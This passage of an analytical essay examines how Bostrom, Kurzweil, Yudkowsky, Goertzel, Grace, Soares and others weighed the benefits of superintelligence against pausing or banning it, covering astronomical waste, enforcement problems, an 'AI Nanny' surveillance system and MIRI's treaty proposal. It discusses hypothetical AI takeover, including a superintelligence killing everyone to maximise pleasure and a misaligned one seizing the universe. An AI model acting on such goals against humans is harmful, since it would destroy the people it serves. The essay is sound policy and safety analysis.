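| Lives lost per second of delay | about 10²⁹ | more than 10¹³ |

The last row assumes a life of about a century, or roughly three billion seconds. Even on the lower estimate, for each second that humanity delays settling the supercluster, more than ten trillion people who might have lived never will.

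Bostrom argued that a utilitarian, who wants as much total wellbeing as possible, should put preventing existential catastrophe ahead of hastening space settlement. He accepted that bringing settlement forward by even one second would do more good than almost any charity. But an existential catastrophe would destroy all or nearly all of the future, whereas a delay would lose only a small part of it.

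Bostrom compared the two losses by noting that galaxies last for billions of years. If the settled future lasted one billion years and each year were worth about the same, cutting existential risk by one percentage point would gain 1% of that future, or ten million years' worth, and so would justify a delay of that length. His own figure was "over 10 million years", which makes sense if the future lasts longer than a billion years.

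On these figures, even a century's pause would lose only one ten-millionth of the future, so it would be worthwhile if it reduced existential risk by more than a hundred-thousandth of a percentage point. In the first section's example, a pause for research was worthwhile unless it lost more than 37.5% of the prize. Losing that much through delay alone would take 375 million years.

Because the future is so long, even a long delay loses little of it. Bostrom concluded that a standard utilitarian should always choose safety over speed when the two conflict, and summarized this advice as "Minimize existential risk!" But his definition of existential risk includes permanently curtailed potential, so the advice supports waiting ten thousand years if that helps, but never giving up permanently.

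According to the Effective Altruism Forum's reference entry *astronomical waste*, Bostrom introduced the phrase for the loss from delaying expansion into space, but later writers typically use it for the loss from failing to expand or doing it badly.

### Whether unborn people count

The argument for patience depends on counting it as a loss when possible people are never born. Standard utilitarians hold the total view, which counts this as a loss because the world contains less wellbeing than it could have. A person-affecting view considers only how things go for people who exist or will exist anyway, and holds that nobody is harmed by never being born.

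Bostrom argued that if nobody now alive will survive long enough to benefit from settling space, a person-affecting utilitarian should treat preventing extinction as one very important cause among several. Sudden extinction would then take an average of perhaps forty years of life from each of six billion people. He considered this a huge disaster, but on roughly the same scale as poverty, hunger and disease.

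He thought it unwise, however, to put the chance that some living people would survive that long below 1%. They might live for billions of years with greatly expanded minds, and even a small chance of that could be worth an astronomical amount to them. Extinction would then deprive them of far more, but so would dying of old age before the technology arrived. A person-affecting utilitarian would have to balance the two dangers. The total view allows a delay of ten million years in return for a one-percentage-point reduction in risk, but such a delay would be useless to everyone alive today.

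Bostrom had noticed the difficulty in 2002. If a desirable future has to include many of the people now alive, then even a smooth transition to a posthuman world eighty years later would count as a shriek, unless people found a way to survive until then. On that view, the 150,000 deaths a day would be part of a disaster already in progress. He called this a profound problem about value and didn't try to solve it.

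The disagreement affects practical questions, such as whether people should welcome faster computer hardware, which Bostrom (2014) considered in *Superintelligence*. From an impersonal point of view, which counts future lives whoever lives them, he thought faster hardware was probably bad because it would leave less time for civilisation to mature and for people to work out how to control a superintelligence. From a person-affecting point of view, he thought it was desirable because a better chance that living people would see the intelligence explosion probably mattered more than any increase in existential risk. One blog commenter wrote, "I want it to go fast, damn it!", and Bostrom feared that many others felt the same way.

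Bostrom gave opposite answers about speed without changing his estimate of how good a superintelligence could be, so expecting a good future doesn't by itself determine whether people should hurry towards it.

The argument for patience doesn't require strict utilitarianism. In *Astronomical Waste*, Bostrom allowed that friendship, beauty and good character may matter as well as happiness, and that people may discount the future to some degree. The argument requires only that some significant part of what matters keeps increasing with the number of lives.

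In 2013 he also quoted the philosopher Robert Adams, who thought people owe some loyalty to humanity's future as a shared project of making society more just, seeking knowledge and developing the arts. That loyalty is a good reason to prevent extinction even if unborn people don't count morally. It is a much weaker reason to reject a world without superintelligence, where people would still pursue those aims.

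Bostrom was not willing to let everyone alive be killed for the sake of the largest possible total good. In *Superintelligence* he imagined a machine that does whatever is morally best, and supposed that only the balance of pleasure over suffering matters. The machine might kill everyone and convert all the matter within reach into the most efficient source of pleasure. He was inclined to set aside the Milky Way for humans and let the machine have the other hundred billion galaxies, which would sacrifice a tiny fraction of the total good and save everyone. Someone with that preference gives existing people extra weight, and might therefore want a better reason for a delay of several centuries than the total view requires.

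### A letter to the reader, and the cosmic endowment

It is hard to feel anything about 10²⁹ people who will never exist. *Letter from Utopia* (Bostrom, 2008) instead addresses the reader directly, in the voice of the reader's possible future self, who hopes to become real. The future self asks the reader to remember a moment of bliss and how soon "the ever-falling soot of ordinary life" covered it. He writes that the moment is no closer to his present life than the word "sun" in yellow ink is to the sun.

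He then recommends three transformations. The first is to make life secure, above all by defeating ageing. The second is to expand the mind beyond that of any human genius, and the third is to raise wellbeing by changing the parts of the brain that produce suffering.

In *Astronomical Waste*, the people who lose most are those who are never born. In *Letter from Utopia*, the reader loses too, and can want the life it describes without accepting any theory about the unborn. This probably makes the appeal persuasive to more people, but it also changes the advice about timing. A total utilitarian can accept a utopia that only benefits people born ten thousand years from now, while a reader who wants to live there needs it to exist within their lifetime. In the version that Bostrom revised in 2020, the letter's fictional writer describes guilt in Utopia as "our knowledge that we could have created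 Utopia sooner".

The letter's writer also speaks for contemporaries who may never exist, including children not yet born and artificial persons whom someone might one day create. "We are all dependent on you to make us real," he writes. The total view is much easier to accept in this form, because the possible person asking for help is also the reader.

Bostrom's letter writer also fears that the pursuit of Utopia "will bring out the worst in you", and he compares careless seekers to moths that burn in the light. He advises people to go easy on engineering paradise until they are wise enough to do it properly, and offers no blueprint or timetable. He never mentions superintelligence, and medicine, brain enhancement or uploading might achieve the three transformations without it. So he makes giving up on radical technology look terrible, but he doesn't ask anyone to build AI.

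Most of *Superintelligence* concerns what could go wrong. The AI researcher Ben Goertzel (2015), in a review also called *Superintelligence*, read the book as an argument for heavy regulation, perhaps even for limiting advanced AI to a small group of government-approved researchers. Yet in the last sentence, Bostrom describes humanity's main moral priority as both reducing existential risk and reaching a path that leads to "a compassionate and jubilant use of humanity's cosmic endowment".

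The cosmic endowment is the matter and energy that humanity could eventually reach, the same resources that Bostrom had described in 2003 as going to waste. He added that this was the priority "at least from an impersonal and secular perspective", so he again relied on the value of future lives. He also admitted that his vision was still rather vague and defined mainly by what to avoid. The ending therefore gives a reason to want superintelligence eventually, but no reason to want it soon.

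### Long pauses, permanent bans and other routes to the same future

Bostrom compared humanity to a rocket in mid-air. A rocket is fairly safe on the launch pad and can travel through space for a very long time, but if it hovers it will run out of fuel and crash. He therefore thought humanity should not try to stay at its present stage of development indefinitely. But he doubted that the shortest path to technological maturity was necessarily the best, because some technologies might doom any civilisation that acquires them before it has enough insight and coordination.

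The rocket also illustrates a limit of the ten-million-year figure, which assumes that waiting is otherwise safe. Bostrom mentioned that the Stern Review, a British government report on climate change, assumed a 0.1% chance of human extinction each year. If this risk continues during a pause and a successful superintelligence would end it, the pause in the first section's example is worthwhile only if it lasts less than about 470 years. That is still long enough for a great deal of research.

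Anyone who accepts Bostrom's reasoning should worry less about how long a pause will last than about whether anybody will be able to end it. If the settled future would last a billion years, a 1% chance that a pause never ends is as bad as a certain delay of ten million years. Bostrom warned in 2013 that a system strong enough to monitor the whole world could lead to permanent stagnation under a repressive regime. According to Mindplex's *Bostrom on AI development*, his 2026 paper includes permanent relinquishment among the ways a real pause could backfire.

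A ban would, however, be extremely hard to make permanent in the relevant sense. Bostrom himself wrote that the longer the period considered, the more likely a technological plateau is to end, in either further progress or collapse. A ban that lasted a million years and then lapsed would use up only 0.1% of a billion-year future, leaving aside any disasters in the meantime. Joy's code of conduct and laboratory inspections are unlikely to last nearly that long. On this reckoning, relinquishment would be a catastrophe only if something like an unshakeable surveillance state enforced it, or if humanity died out while it was in force.

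Another difficulty is that people might reach most of their potential without superintelligence. In *Astronomical Waste*, Bostrom counted ordinary human minds, in bodies or in computers. Suppose that people could settle the stars without superintelligent machines but would take ten thousand years longer. Giving up such machines for ever would then shorten a billion-year future by 0.001%, and would be the right choice if it reduced existential risk by more than 0.001 percentage points.

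In that case, superintelligence would mostly help people arrive earlier, and Bostrom had shown that the benefit of arriving earlier is small. To reject relinquishment on the total view, someone has to believe that people could never get there without superintelligence or that they would probably destroy themselves first. Bostrom gave a reason for the second belief in 2002, when he wrote that an early superintelligence would help reduce other dangers. He did not argue for the first in *Astronomical Waste*.

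People could also have a very long future without leaving Earth. Bostrom calculated that a billion people at a time, for the billion years or so that the planet may remain habitable, would amount to 10¹⁶ lives of normal length. These lives could be considerably better than those of most people today. He compared this figure with a possible 10⁵² lives in software, which is 10³⁶ times as many. Many people would still call a billion good years on Earth a success, and they would not consider a ban on superintelligence a catastrophe if it made those years more likely.

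In *The Precipice* (2020), Toby Ord, a philosopher who worked with Bostrom at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, defined an existential catastrophe as the destruction of humanity's long-term potential and proposed three stages for protecting and fulfilling that potential. People should first reach "existential security", a state in which existential risk is low and stays low. They should then begin a "long reflection" on what kind of future would be best, and only afterwards try to achieve it. Ord guessed that it would be worth spending centuries or more on the reflection before making any major irreversible change. Ordinary life and most kinds of progress would continue in the meantime.

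A commenter in *Superintelligence 29*, the final session of an online reading group on Bostrom's book, had made the cruder suggestion that a world dictator who wanted to reduce existential risk would ideally slow all scientific advance and wait for philosophy to catch up. Ord's order of events handles the problem of the hovering rocket better, because people first make the world secure and then lose very little with each further year of thinking.

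Someone who accepts Ord's long reflection, which he did not propose as a ban on AI, could want a superintelligence first, to help make the world secure, or could want people to finish thinking before anyone builds one. If superintelligence has to wait, everyone alive today will probably die before it arrives, unless ordinary medicine defeats ageing. On the total view this is a small loss, but it would be a serious objection for a reader who hopes to become the future self who writes Bostrom's letter.

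## What these authors said about halting AI when they addressed it

Bostrom's reasoning about lost potential makes a permanent ban on superintelligence look disastrous and a long pause look cheap. But when he and other early writers discussed whether people should stop building AI, they mostly argued about whether stopping was possible and whether it would make anyone safer. They gave four main reasons against a halt:

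- *A halt cannot be enforced.* Somebody will build AI anyway.
- *The wrong people would go first.* Careful researchers would obey a ban, while careless or hostile ones would not.
- *A good superintelligence would protect people.* Without it, they have to survive nuclear weapons, engineered diseases and nanotechnology on their own.
- *Abstaining forfeits the benefits.* People would go on dying of diseases that a superintelligence could cure.

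Only the last reason depends on how good the future could be, so someone who hopes for nothing from AI beyond survival could still accept the other three.

### Benefits as a reason not to stop

Kurzweil appealed most plainly to benefits. He first answered Joy's call for relinquishment in *Promise and Peril* (Kurzweil, 2000), where he argued that the new technologies were inevitable and proposed ethical guidelines and responsible oversight. He gave a longer answer in his book *The Singularity Is Near* (2005).

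Kurzweil distinguished several meanings of relinquishment. Ted Kaczynski, the terrorist known as the Unabomber, wanted to give up modern technology altogether. The environmental writer Bill McKibben thought people already had enough technology and should stop there. Others would give up whole fields, such as nanotechnology. Kurzweil rejected all of these but accepted "fine-grained" relinquishment, giving up particular dangerous products, such as machines that can copy themselves in the wild. Even then, he wanted exceptions for a planetary immune system of tiny robots and for probes to other stars.

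Kurzweil asked whether anyone would tell millions of cancer patients that researchers were abandoning their treatments because somebody might misuse the same technology. He wrote that each year of delay in heart disease treatments causes a million deaths in the United States, and complained that regulators give such deaths little weight compared with the possible risks of a new therapy. He considered broad relinquishment unethical as well as impractical, so he would presumably have objected even to an effective ban.

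He also thought that only a totalitarian world government could enforce broad relinquishment. Even then, he expected secret work to continue and to favour the most destructive uses, while responsible scientists lost the tools they needed to develop defences.

Most of Kurzweil's examples concern medicine, and they don't transfer easily to superintelligence. A ban on superintelligent machines would cause a million deaths a year only if people needed such machines to cure heart disease. He also admitted that nobody had a technical method guaranteed to protect against a powerful AI with bad goals. He hoped that AI developed in an open market would reflect the values of the society around it. This is a weak safeguard against something he called an existential risk, so his case depends mostly on AI's benefits and supposed inevitability.

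Kurzweil, who stressed the benefits a halt would forfeit more than the other writers did, could still accept a short, well-defined delay. He approved of the ten-month moratorium on gene-splicing in the 1970s, which gave biologists time to agree on safety rules at a conference in Asilomar, California, and he expected other fields might occasionally need something similar.

*Embrace, Don't Relinquish, the Future*, the transhumanist reply to Joy from 2000, used the benefits differently, to explain why a ban would fail. It argued that six billion people, many of them desperate for the medical and material benefits, would not "go along with your master plan", and that forcing them would turn a "utopian fantasy" into a "frightening dystopia". Someone could agree with that prediction and still wish that people wanted the technology less.

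### A ban that needs everyone's cooperation

Yudkowsky set out the enforcement problem most carefully in his chapter "Artificial Intelligence as a Positive and Negative Factor in Global Risk", in Bostrom and Cirkovic's *Global Catastrophic Risks* (2008). He sorted strategies for reducing risk by how many people must cooperate. A unanimous strategy fails if even one small group defects. A majoritarian strategy needs most voters, legislators or countries, and usually takes decades. A local strategy needs only enough talent and money in one place. Yudkowsky thought raising a hundred million dollars for a project was hard, but vastly easier than changing global politics.

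He thought slowing a dangerous technology would be difficult but would need only most people to cooperate. Halting or relinquishing one tended to require "an impossible unanimous strategy", because a single defector could still build an AI that killed everyone. He compared this to dealing from a deck of cards, where anyone who keeps dealing will eventually turn up the ace of clubs.

He therefore looked for a local strategy. If the first AI to pass some threshold of intelligence becomes powerful enough to stop all later ones, people have to get Friendly AI right only once. But they have to do it on the first try and before anyone less careful succeeds, which he called a challenge of "extreme difficulty". He spent far more pages on this strategy than on the alternative, which he considered impossible.

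The more groups there are that could break a ban, the less likely it is to hold. If each group capable of building a dangerous AI independently has a 99% chance of respecting the ban, the chance that all of them comply is 97% with three groups, 37% with a hundred, and about 1 in 23,000 with a thousand. Yudkowsky expected the number of such groups to grow, and joked that the minimum IQ needed to destroy the world drops by one point every eighteen months.

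He also thought inspectors would have little to look for. A nuclear programme needs uranium and large, visible plants, but he thought the raw material for AI was already "in your wristwatch, cellphone, and dishwasher" and only the knowledge was missing. This prediction could turn out wrong. If the most capable systems need rare chips in enormous buildings, a ban would have to restrict far fewer people.

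*Responses to catastrophic AGI risk* (2015), by Sotala, who worked at MIRI, and Yampolskiy, a computer scientist at the University of Louisville, mentions some grounds for thinking so. The paper surveys proposals for dealing with artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that performs at or above the human level across many kinds of task. One writer it covers, Gwern Branwen, had pointed out that faster chips come from a few expensive factories, which governments could regulate and nobody could build in secret. Sotala and Yampolskiy added that advanced research tends to need large investments that might be visible even without extreme surveillance.

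They still rejected relinquishment, mainly because they knew of no general-purpose technology like AGI that people had given up for good. McKibben had offered historical examples, including China giving up seafaring in the 1400s and Japan giving up firearms in the 1600s. They replied in the survey that China now has a navy and Japan fought in the Second World War. Western countries did give up the pesticide DDT and the chemicals that damage the ozone layer, but those had reasonable substitutes. James Hughes, another writer in the survey, objected to Joy's use of the treaty against biological weapons as a model. Countries that gave up such weapons kept doing peaceful biology, including vaccine research, but Hughes saw no similar line between safe and dangerous AI.

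China and Japan are weak precedents for a permanent ban but rather better ones for a pause. Japan did without guns for two centuries, which is not permanent but is a long time to study a problem. It was also unusually isolated, so it could give up guns without much fear of neighbours who kept theirs. Sotala and Yampolskiy asked whether relinquishment could be permanent and treated temporary restrictions separately, as regulation.

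Sotala and Yampolskiy viewed regulation more favorably, even though it faces much of the same difficulty. One uncooperative country might be enough to cause a catastrophe, and limits in one place could encourage others to hurry. The economist James Miller had suggested that a country might start a nuclear war rather than lose the race to AGI. But Sotala and Yampolskiy considered an arms race one of the worst possible outcomes, and noted that governments had regulated many technologies internationally. They supported regulation but did not know which kind would work. One proposal they described was a treaty under which governments would temporarily prohibit research if a body of experts found a "reasonable level of concern".

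Yudkowsky would not argue for restricting the use of supercomputers in AI research, because he doubted that restrictions would help and expected AI researchers to fight them "tooth and nail". But if such a proposal somehow got far through the political process, he wouldn't spend much effort opposing it, since he did not expect "the good guys" to need supercomputers. Someone who wanted any superintelligence as soon as possible would have opposed the restriction. If Yudkowsky wanted only a Friendly one, his indifference is harder to interpret, because he thought the restriction would not affect that project.

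### What happens to a world without superintelligence

Bostrom advised in 2003 that people should build superintelligence carefully but soon, because even if they could enforce a halt, they would still have to survive other risks. Shortly before giving that advice, he described lives spent in "joyful game-playing" and personal growth, and warned of a "false utopia" in which people have irreversibly lost something essential. But he justified the advice itself by the lower overall risk.

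This argument depends on the order in which technologies arrive. Suppose, for illustration, that advanced nanotechnology has a 20% chance of destroying humanity and superintelligence has a 30% chance, and that a successful superintelligence would remove the danger from nanotechnology. If superintelligence comes first, the total risk is 30%. If nanotechnology comes first, people have to survive both, and the total risk is 1 − 0.8 × 0.7, or 44%. Putting nanotechnology first is equally safe only if the extra time reduces the risk from superintelligence from 30% to 12.5%.

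People could also avoid both risks for a while by halting both technologies, but Bostrom thought they would probably one day have to "take the gamble of superintelligence no matter what".

In Bostrom and Cirkovic's volume, Yudkowsky extended the argument to the very long run. He described humanity as "unaging but not immortal", like a person who never grows old but can still die in an accident. To have a 50% chance of surviving another million years, humanity would have to keep its annual risk of extinction below about one in 1.4 million. He doubted that human institutions could be that careful, and suspected that the real alternatives were "becoming smarter or becoming extinct".

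Because its deadline is a million years away, the argument is a good reason not to stay as we are for ever, but a weak reason not to wait fifty years. Yudkowsky himself listed enhanced human intelligence as something else that would help with every technology, and warned only that enhancing people might be no safer or easier than building Friendly AI.

Scott Alexander, a psychiatrist and blogger, thought a world without superintelligence would deteriorate even if no accident destroyed it. His essay "Meditations on Moloch" (2014) uses Moloch, an ancient god associated with child sacrifice, as a symbol of competition that forces everyone to sacrifice what they care about and leaves nobody better off.

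One of his examples is a lake with a thousand fish farms. Each would earn $1,000 a month in clean water, but each farm's waste costs every farm a dollar a month, so when all of them pollute, none earns anything. A filter costs $300 a month. If everyone installs one, everyone earns $700. Then one owner switches his off. He now earns $999 and everyone else earns $699, so the others have a reason to do the same, and eventually they all earn nothing again, even though every owner prefers clean water.

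Alexander saw the same pattern in arms races and in businesses that must cut wages to keep up with their rivals. He thought several protections had so far kept it from destroying everything people value. There are sometimes more resources than people can use. Human bodies have limits, so even a slave owner has to let his slaves sleep. Firms often compete by giving customers what they want, and people sometimes coordinate, usually through governments. He expected technology to weaken these protections. Minds that run as software, for instance, could copy themselves until no spare resources remained, and the copies that gave up music or love to work harder would displace the ones that didn't.

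He concluded that the only lasting escape was a "Gardener", a power over the whole universe that wants what humans want and is too strong for anyone to compete with. Drawing on Bostrom's *Superintelligence*, he argued that people might be able to build one.

If Alexander was right, relinquishment is worth much less than the first section's calculation assumed. In that calculation, a success twice as good as a world without superintelligence needed better than even odds. If competition would eventually reduce that world to a tenth of its value, the same success needs only a 5% chance to break even. This strengthens the case for building superintelligence nearly as much as claiming that success would be enormously valuable, but no one has to believe that claim.

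But Alexander was not writing about a ban on AI, and his argument doesn't fully apply to one. A ban that held everywhere would take remarkable coordination, and people who managed it might also be able to restrain other kinds of destructive competition, including the copying of software minds. It is also unclear how fast the erosion happens, and if it takes centuries, there is plenty of time for a pause. Competition is as old as life, yet people have abolished slavery in most places and shortened the working day. Alexander could answer that they did so during an unusually rich period that won't last.

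His essay is more convincing as an explanation of why a pause would be hard to arrange. AI companies are in much the same position as the fish farmers, since each might prefer a slower, safer race but would lose by slowing down alone.

### Delaying the singularity with an AI Nanny

Ben Goertzel eagerly looked forward to the singularity. In *Does Humanity Need an AI Nanny?* (Goertzel, 2011), he wrote of the "mere" abolition of scarcity, disease and death, and of going further by fundamentally improving the human mind. But he wondered whether it would be best to build a machine that would hold the singularity back.

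Goertzel developed the idea the following year in *Should humanity build a global AI nanny to delay the singularity* (2012). The philosopher David Chalmers had suggested that if no singularity happens in the next few centuries, the most likely reason is that people or human-level AIs lose motivation and decide not to continue. Goertzel described one way this could happen, in which people might create an AI only slightly more intelligent than humans, give it surveillance powers, and have it protect them from dangerous AI, nanotechnology and synthetic biology. The AI could prevent the singularity permanently, or delay it until people better understood how to bring it about in a good way.

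TerminalAwareness and Dixon-Luinenburg list some features of the proposed AI in *Nanny AI*, an entry in LessWrong's reference pages. The Nanny would get information from a global surveillance network, block any technology that might hinder it, reinterpret its goals when humans asked it to, and hand over control to another AI at a time fixed in advance. The delay was meant to give people time to reflect on their values and build a Friendly AI.

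Yudkowsky thought a halt was impossible because nobody could watch every laboratory and basement, and Goertzel's proposal answers that objection with a machine that could do the watching. Goertzel's strong hope for the singularity did not stop him from considering a delay once he had a means of enforcing it. He wanted people eventually to create a singularity "according to our values", so he saw the delay as a way to reach that better future. His 2012 paper allowed for a permanent version, but in 2011 he had recommended a temporary one.

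According to *Nanny AI*, Luke Muehlhauser and Anna Salamon of the Singularity Institute argued that making a Nanny safe would require solving most, if not all, of the problems of building a Friendly AI. The Nanny would be powerful enough to police the world, so a mistake in its goals could be fatal. People who can build a safe Nanny may not need the delay it provides, and those who can't would need the delay before they build it. Goertzel might reply that a machine only a little more intelligent than people is easier to get right, which seems plausible but is hard to know in advance.

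Even if it worked, an AI Nanny that never handed over control would closely resemble the static world government that Bostrom counted as an existential catastrophe. Goertzel acknowledged that the Nanny had its own risks and presented it as a possible necessary evil.

In *Nine Ways to Bias Open-Source AGI Toward Friendliness*, Goertzel and Pitt (2012) wrote that probably nobody would ever find a way to guarantee a friendly AGI, but denied that this left only a choice between "throttling AGI development" and plunging recklessly into the unknown. They favoured open-source development over regulation. According to Sotala and Yampolskiy, Goertzel and Pitt doubted that governments would restrict AGI over speculative long-term risks when its economic benefits were so obvious. It might take an "AGI Sputnik", an achievement as startling as the first satellite, to change politicians' minds, and by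 then human-level AI could arrive before anyone finished negotiating a treaty.

### Why so few people considered slowing down

By 2022, people had been worrying about superintelligence for two decades, but few of them supported proposals to slow AI. Katja Grace, who led the research group AI Impacts, tried to explain why in "Let's think about slowing down AI" (December 2022). In her experience, people who feared extinction from AI readily agreed that one shouldn't speed it up, but mostly dismissed or ignored actively slowing it down.

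She parodied the conversation she had been hearing. In her version, some people say that AI might kill everyone, so they should design a perfectly good, godlike machine to prevent it. They work on this for 15 years and give up because it is too hard. When someone suggests stopping the dangerous AI instead, they dismiss the idea as delusional because it would require coordinating a lot of people.

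The joke is close to Yudkowsky's position in 2008, when he called a halt impossible and Friendly AI extremely difficult. He had a sensible reason to prefer working on Friendly AI, since a few talented programmers can at least attempt a technical problem but have no special ability to negotiate treaties. That explains why a small institute chose technical work, but it doesn't show whether a ban was impossible.

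Grace argued that people underestimate how often societies refrain from using valuable technologies. Her examples included nuclear power, genetically modified food, human cloning and the genetic modification of human embryos. Hardly any country tries to breed cleverer citizens, even though no world government forbids it, and China imprisoned one of its own scientists for editing the genes of babies. These cases weaken the claim that any technology that gives a competitive advantage is unstoppable. They don't fully answer Sotala and Yampolskiy, who were asking about the permanent abandonment of general-purpose technologies. Unlike cloning, which is a single procedure, AI has thousands of uses, and improving it for any one of them may bring dangerous AI closer.

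She also doubted that the race to build AI resembles an ordinary arms race. A country that wins an arms race gains something, but if the winner's machine is likely to kill everyone, including the winner, each side has a reason to hold back whatever the other does. On this view, the priority is to convince governments and companies that the danger is real, which may be easier than getting them to trust one another. This argument is weaker if they disagree about the danger, because the most optimistic competitor then determines how fast the others move.

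Most of the objections she addressed concern feasibility: that coordination is too hard, that China won't stop, or that regulators are too ignorant to help. People around her tended to be enthusiastic about technology, and she insisted that choosing which technologies to build does not make anyone a Luddite. She also suggested imagining how good life could be in the near future without AGI. This advice is most useful to people who find a future without AGI bleak, so she seems to have thought that a lack of other hopes made it harder for some people around her to consider slowing down.

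Grace knew these people and took part in the conversations, so she is a good witness to what they said, but she was writing from memory and did not survey anyone. Her impressions support the idea that a technological utopia was part of the background, but we can't tell from them how many people would have supported a slowdown if they had hoped for less from AI.

### How often forfeited benefits were the stated reason

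The five works that discuss a halt, or a world without superintelligence, in most detail compare as follows:

| Work | A halt would fail | Worse builders would go first | Superintelligence would protect people | The benefits would be lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bostrom, 2003 | Yes | No | Yes, the main reason | Described, but not used in the final argument |
| Kurzweil, 2005 | Yes | Yes | Partly | Yes |
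| Yudkowsky, 2008 | Yes, the main reason | Yes | Yes | Described, but not used against a halt |
| Alexander, 2014 | Implied | Implied | Yes, the main reason | Partly |
| Sotala and Yampolskiy, 2015 | Yes, the main reason | Yes | No | Only as an obstacle to regulation |

Of the five, only Kurzweil clearly gave the loss of AI's benefits as a separate reason not to halt it. Alexander comes close, since he wanted a superintelligence to help human values flourish as well as stop their decline. Yudkowsky used the argument in 2000, when he objected even to a delay that could be sustained, but his 2008 chapter discussed the end of disease and halting AI in separate parts without connecting them. Most of these authors did not say that they rejected a halt mainly because they wanted utopia.

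Bostrom and Yudkowsky may not have needed to discuss the benefits that halting AI would forfeit. They believed that somebody would eventually build superintelligence, and this belief was enough for their conclusion. Someone who is sure that a ban will fail doesn't have to decide whether a successful one would be good. They may therefore have cared a great deal about those benefits even though they didn't mention them.

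Hope can also influence which beliefs people check. Someone who longs for a superintelligence would welcome the claim that nobody can stop it, and might accept it after a few paragraphs about hidden laboratories. Yudkowsky wrote whole papers about the obstacles to Friendly AI, but dismissed unanimous strategies as "unworkable" in a single sentence. He might have done this because he preferred one answer, or because he thought the question was easy.

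Anthony Berglas, who was far from a utopian enthusiast, wanted governments to outlaw more powerful processors and destroy the existing ones. He later told Sotala and Yampolskiy that he no longer believed such a restriction, or anything else, could prevent AGI. Hope for utopia probably doesn't explain his change of mind. He had badly wanted to stop AI, yet he came to agree with the enthusiasts that it was impossible, so the enforcement argument could persuade even people who didn't want to believe it.

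## Soares and Yudkowsky: wanting superintelligence and asking for a halt (2022–2026)

Nate Soares, a former Google engineer who is president of MIRI, thinks it would be a terrible mistake to give up superintelligence permanently, but he wants governments to stop everyone from building it. He described what he hopes for in a 2022 post, "Superintelligent AI is necessary for an amazing future, but far from sufficient", which his colleague Rob Bensinger expanded from a shorter draft. In September 2025 he and Yudkowsky published the book "If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies", which argues that a superintelligence built with anything like current techniques would cause human extinction.

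### How Soares ranked possible futures

Soares ranked four futures. The first, far above the others, was one in which people align a superintelligence with what they would ideally want. The second was one in which humans never build a superintelligence. The third, which he placed with much less confidence, was one in which a random alien species uses its own superintelligence to take over our part of the universe. The last was one in which people build a superintelligence with the wrong goals.

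He also guessed how a world without superintelligence would turn out if no aliens interfered. Converted from odds to percentages, his guesses are:

| Outcome | What it means | Chance |
|---|---|---|
| Strong utopia | At least 95% of the possible value | 14% |
| Weak utopia | Less than that, but at least as good as filling the reachable universe with splendid human civilisations | 68% |
| Pretty good | Less again, but at least as good as filling it with fairly happy lives like those of 2022 | 3% |
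| Conscious "meh" | Less again, but no worse than an empty universe, with plenty of conscious experience | 7% |
| Unconscious "meh" | Equally poor, with little or no conscious experience | 7% |
| Weak dystopia | Worse than an empty universe | 1% |
| Strong dystopia | About as bad as physically possible | About 0% |

He warned that the numbers were rough and unstable, but they put people's chance of at least a weak utopia above four in five. That is surprisingly optimistic for someone who called permanently forgoing superintelligence "catastrophically bad".

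But weak utopia covers a huge range, and Soares expected a future without superintelligence to be "orders of magnitude worse" than one with an aligned superintelligence, which makes *U* at least 100 in the first section's terms. He reasoned that deciding what the future should look like is a subtle problem, and that human minds can hold fewer than ten things in working memory. People might eventually do much of what a superintelligence would have done, but only if enormous numbers of them worked together very slowly and never got stuck under a bad regime.

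He also expected aliens to interfere. If life rarely arises, humans should have appeared at a random time in the universe's history. But if it arises easily, expansionist species will eventually take all the resources, so any new species has to appear before then. Humans seem to have appeared early, which suggested to him that aliens exist. He gave odds of 4 to 1 that humanity without superintelligence would eventually lose to aliens or to an AI they had built. Combined with the table, these odds leave only about a 16% chance that people stay in control and reach at least a weak utopia.

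The argument about aliens is very speculative and gives no reason to hurry. Soares expected the nearest aliens to be more than 100 million light years away, so pausing for a century would hardly matter.

His bleak view of a world without superintelligence also assumes that people don't radically enhance human intelligence. He said he could imagine such a world lasting only if someone running a simulation or a permanent dictatorship kept stopping us. A world that bans AI but lets people become much more intelligent should lose less.

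When a reader asked what Soares meant by value, a commenter answered that readers should use their own idea of what makes an outcome better or worse. Someone who would be content with a billion good years on Earth could therefore accept all of Soares's predictions and still think that humanity would lose little by giving up superintelligence.

### Why a careless superintelligence would be worth so little

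Soares hoped that people would one day build conscious machines with new kinds of wants and joys "to be our friends and partners as we explore the galaxies". But he agreed with Yudkowsky's argument in "Value is Fragile" that a machine with the wrong goals would produce almost nothing of value, and added an argument about consciousness.

He imagined a machine that performs a random series of actions and then checks whether the universe is full of paperclips. If it isn't, the machine resets time and tries another series. The only history that lasts is one in which factories spread through space, make paperclips and survive every attempt to destroy them. The machine never plans or learns, but an observer would think a brilliant mind had arranged these events.

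Nobody can build such a machine, but the example shows that something could steer the world towards a very precise result without feeling anything. Soares suspected that human consciousness is largely an accident of our evolution. Aliens would also have evolved, so he thought they might share some of what we care about, whereas an AI made with current methods probably would not. He put the chance that a misaligned superintelligence would lead to a universe with hardly any conscious experience at about 90%.

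The thought experiment makes an unconscious superintelligence conceivable, but it can't establish how likely one is. Soares acknowledged that he had left out most of his reasons for thinking consciousness is so accidental.

### From a protective AI to a treaty

Soares already wanted a delay in 2022. He was in a hurry to solve alignment only because other people were racing to build AGI. He thought ordinary measures would not contain AGI because software is easy to copy. The best plan he had heard of was to use one of the first AGIs to stop people from building more. Humanity could then take as long as it needed to align a superintelligence with more ambitious goals. Like Goertzel's AI Nanny, the plan needs a safe and very powerful machine before the pause can begin.

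He and Yudkowsky now want governments to provide the delay. MIRI (2025) says it worked mainly on technical research until about 2022 and then turned to raising the alarm. In its 2024 communications strategy, MIRI said it was demanding a worldwide halt because it believed nothing less would prevent disaster.

MIRI's governance researchers then drafted a treaty. In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) proposed halting dangerous advances while letting people keep the safe uses of AI they already have. The treaty would limit the size of training runs, and inspectors would check compliance partly by tracking AI chips. Scher and colleagues believed it would work if governments adopted it at once, though better techniques could weaken it later. They acknowledged that the political will did not yet exist.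 To show that a deal might be possible, MIRI has compiled statements in which Chinese officials express willingness to cooperate on governing AI.

In 2008 Yudkowsky dismissed a worldwide halt as impossible. He now asks for one, though he still hopes for a transformed future. This suggests that he originally objected more because a halt would be hard to enforce than because it would sacrifice the benefits of superintelligence. But he has also become far more pessimistic about alignment, and someone who expects to die without a treaty may support one even if he thinks it will probably fail.

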